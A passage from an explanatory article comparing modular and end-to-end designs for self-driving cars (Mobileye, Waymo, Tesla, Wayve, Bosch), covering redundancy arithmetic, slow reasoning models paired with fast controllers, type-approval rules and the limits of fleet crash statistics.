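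The planner's training suggests that it really drives from this description. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) explains that the driving policy learns by playing against simulated road users, in a simulator that generates sensing states instead of realistic images. A policy trained this way must be able to drive without latent camera features. The one exception to this readable route is an additional output from the perception network that goes directly to control commands, which the slides describe as acceptable only as a less reliable backup.

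Mobileye adds formal safety rules, called RSS, and a method for combining systems whose outputs conflict. For example, a primary system predicts where the lane is, and a second system, the guardian, checks whether that prediction is valid. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the prediction of a third system, the fallback.

Suppose each of the three fails independently in one case out of 1,000. The combination gives a wrong answer in three situations:

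- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too.
- The primary is right, the guardian wrongly rejects it, and the fallback is wrong.

Each happens about once in a million cases, so the total failure rate is about three in a million instead of one in 1,000. Like Mobileye's earlier bound on rare failures, this estimate assumes that the systems seldom fail together. A camera-based guardian would be of little use if the same glare had blinded the primary.

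### Slow advisers and fast controllers

Waymo and Mobileye both add a slower model that can reason about unusual scenes. Waymo's is based on Google's Gemini and uses camera images. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, this model can suggest another route. Waymo considers such models too slow and too weak at judging space to control the car on their own.

Mobileye's slow model doesn't output a path either. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports that the model changes the planner's priorities, for example so that the car avoids overtaking or yields more readily. If a police officer blocks the lane, the fast system avoids hitting the officer, and the slow one recognises that the officer is directing traffic. A person could read an instruction such as "avoid overtaking" to learn why the car became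 more cautious, but not how it chose its speed a moment later.

Builders of humanoid robots use the same division between slow and fast processing, but with a less readable link. Helix, which the US company Figure announced in February 2025, has a vision-language network that runs seven to nine times a second and a small movement network that runs 200 times a second. The slow network passes the fast one a latent vector, which a person can't read. The two-part robot policies that Grant and colleagues studied have a similar division and also lack a readable link. Tesla plans to use the network from its cars as the basis for its humanoid robot, Optimus.

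### Stop signs, puddles and cost

Mobileye defends its design with the example of stop signs, where most drivers slow down without stopping completely. A network that imitates the most likely human action learns this incorrect behaviour. Tesla defends its design with the example of a puddle, which a car can either drive through or avoid by briefly entering the oncoming lane. The right choice depends on the puddle, the traffic and the visibility, and Elluswamy doubts that anyone could write adequate rules for such cases.

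Both examples are convincing, but they concern different kinds of decision. The law specifies what to do at a stop sign, so a program can check whether the car complies, but no law specifies how large a puddle justifies crossing the centre line. A network that chooses among paths, with a checker that rejects illegal or dangerous ones, can handle both. Waymo and GM describe roughly this design.

Both sides also claim an advantage in situations the car has never met. Wayve's engineers told Shirouzu that rules become brittle in situations nobody anticipated. Missy Cummings, a professor of robotics at George Mason University, says in Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that end-to-end learning works well in normal conditions but could fail when a scene no longer matches its training data. None of the companies' accounts reports a fair test, which would give both kinds of system the same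 unusual scenes. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, did tell Axios that the company tried pure end-to-end systems and that they failed to meet its safety standard. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that demanding more safeguards also favours the company with the longest head start.

In a post quoted on a blog by qwagrox, Tesla's Elluswamy concedes that modular systems may be easier to develop and debug at first. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Yoshida that engineers need some structure in the middle of the network where they can "wiretap" what is going on. The car supplier Bosch keeps separate blocks for perception, fusion and planning. Its technology chief, Mathias Pillin, said at a conference that this lets engineers choose how to train the blocks, including end to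 end, and that the interfaces adapt along the way. An adapted interface may no longer match its label, as with leaking concept scores. When an audience member asked how interpretable Bosch's interfaces were, Pillin gave no clear answer.

A company can train an end-to-end system on recorded driving without paying people to label every object, and it needs fewer programmers to connect the modules. Koopman considers this a large part of the attraction. He calls the approach "seductive" because the first 90% takes much less work, but also dangerous for safety. Mobileye reduces manual labelling by having offline software label recordings using later frames and more expensive sensors.

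Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also argue that training on all sensors at once can waste data. If radar and lidar are easy to learn from and wrong in only one case in 1,000, then once the network has learned to use them, almost no examples train it to use the camera. In their synthetic example, joint training stays stuck at that error rate for about T/ε steps, where T is the time needed to learn from the camera alone and ε is the error rate. At one error in 1,000, that is 1,000 times as long as learning from the camera alone. But they made the camera's signal a product of three values, which gradient training is known to learn unusually badly, so the delay in a real car could be much shorter.

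**Computation.** Readable parts can reduce the computation needed for simulation. Mobileye says it can generate a billion hours of simulated driving overnight because it has to compute only the positions and movements of road users. Tesla's policy needs video, so its simulator has to generate images for eight cameras at 36 frames a second. Elluswamy joked that the only drawback was the expense. The advantage is less clear on the road. Mobileye acknowledges in its slides that each part of a multi-part system needs to be very efficient, and reports a redesigned object detector that runs about 100 times as fast as a standard one. Tesla expects a single network to have a more predictable delay.

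The two camps' designs have also become more similar. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo's cars now use a model trained end to end, as Tesla's do. Tesla trains outputs for objects, lanes and signals, which a pipeline would also have. The larger remaining difference is what happens after the network proposes a path.

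### What approval rules ask for

In Europe, authorities have to approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. In *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, Dickmann (2025), an engineering consultant, describes riding in one of Wayve's test cars. He was impressed by how it handled narrow German streets, but he expects the hardest questions about end-to-end systems to concern explainability and the safety case, which is the structured argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough. He has worked with ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, and with the regulations of UNECE, the UN body that sets international vehicle rules.

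UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the manufacturer to explain the system as a whole by describing its functions and safety concept to the approval authority. The car must also record events such as requests for the driver to take over. The regulation does not require a human-readable reason for each steering movement. A manufacturer with readable modules can test them one by one and use the results in its safety case, while a manufacturer with one network has to rely more on tests of the whole car.

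Evidence about training and test data could fill part of this gap. Researchers at the University of Warwick and Wayve have developed a framework for testing the datasets behind self-driving systems, whatever the systems' architecture. University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) reports that the researchers presented it to UNECE. Such a test could show that a dataset contains too few cyclists at night, but good coverage doesn't prove that the network learned to avoid cyclists.

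An audit can also cover a company's procedures. In May 2026, according to Mobileye's *AV Safety*, the German testing organisation TÜV SÜD certified Mobileye's safety approach for driverless operation. The certificate covers the company's safety management system, so it doesn't show that a readable scene description makes the car drive more safely.

### Why fleet records don't settle the question

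Waymo and Tesla both publish favourable comparisons with human drivers. Their design descriptions don't explain how the companies matched roads, drivers and types of crash, so readers can't use the figures to rank architectures. Even with well-matched figures, it would be hard to isolate the effect of interpretable modules.

Most Tesla owners who use the company's self-driving software have to watch the road and intervene when it makes a mistake. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the driver corrects 999 out of 1,000. The car then crashes once in 10 million miles. A driverless car that crashes once in 5 million miles appears half as safe, although its software makes dangerous mistakes 500 times less often. Tesla also runs some robotaxis in Texas with nobody at the wheel, and only those trips are comparable with Waymo's in terms of supervision.

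Two equally safe driving systems can have different average crash rates because they drive on different roads. Suppose each crashes once in 8 million motorway miles and once in 2 million city miles. If one does 80% of its driving on motorways and the other 20%, the first averages 5 million miles per crash and the second about 2.4 million.

Waymo combines cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps. Tesla relies on cameras and does not use such maps. Wayve supports several sensor sets, and the car that Dickmann rode in had cameras and some radar. A crash that lidar or a better map would have prevented is not evidence for or against end-to-end training.

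TMTPost's *让人类交出方向盘* reports that Tesla had 476 robotaxis registered in Texas on 22 September 2026. If each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover about 17 million miles a year. At one serious crash per 5 million miles, it would have three or four crashes in that time. If three were observed, the plausible long-run average would range from 0.6 to 8.8 a year, which is too wide to distinguish a very good system from a mediocre one.

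Waymo's 200 million miles span several years in which the company replaced small modules with larger models. Koopman told Yoshida that a robotaxi with a new architecture is effectively a different vehicle, and that claims based on its old safety record are suspect. Cummings suspected that end-to-end learning was the reason Waymo cars had turned into oncoming traffic in some videos. She said this before Waymo had described its current design, and the videos can't show whether such errors became more frequent or what caused them.

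Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at Warwick, told Shirouzu that he expects end-to-end systems to be quicker to develop, but he would not call either technology safer. A company could get better evidence by running the same car through the same scenes in its own simulator with the validation layer on, with it off, and with a planner that receives only the readable outputs. Waymo has the closed-loop simulator and structured data to do this. Thirumalai's remark about pure end-to-end systems suggests that the company has already made some similar comparison, but neither the interview nor Waymo's post gives the numbers.
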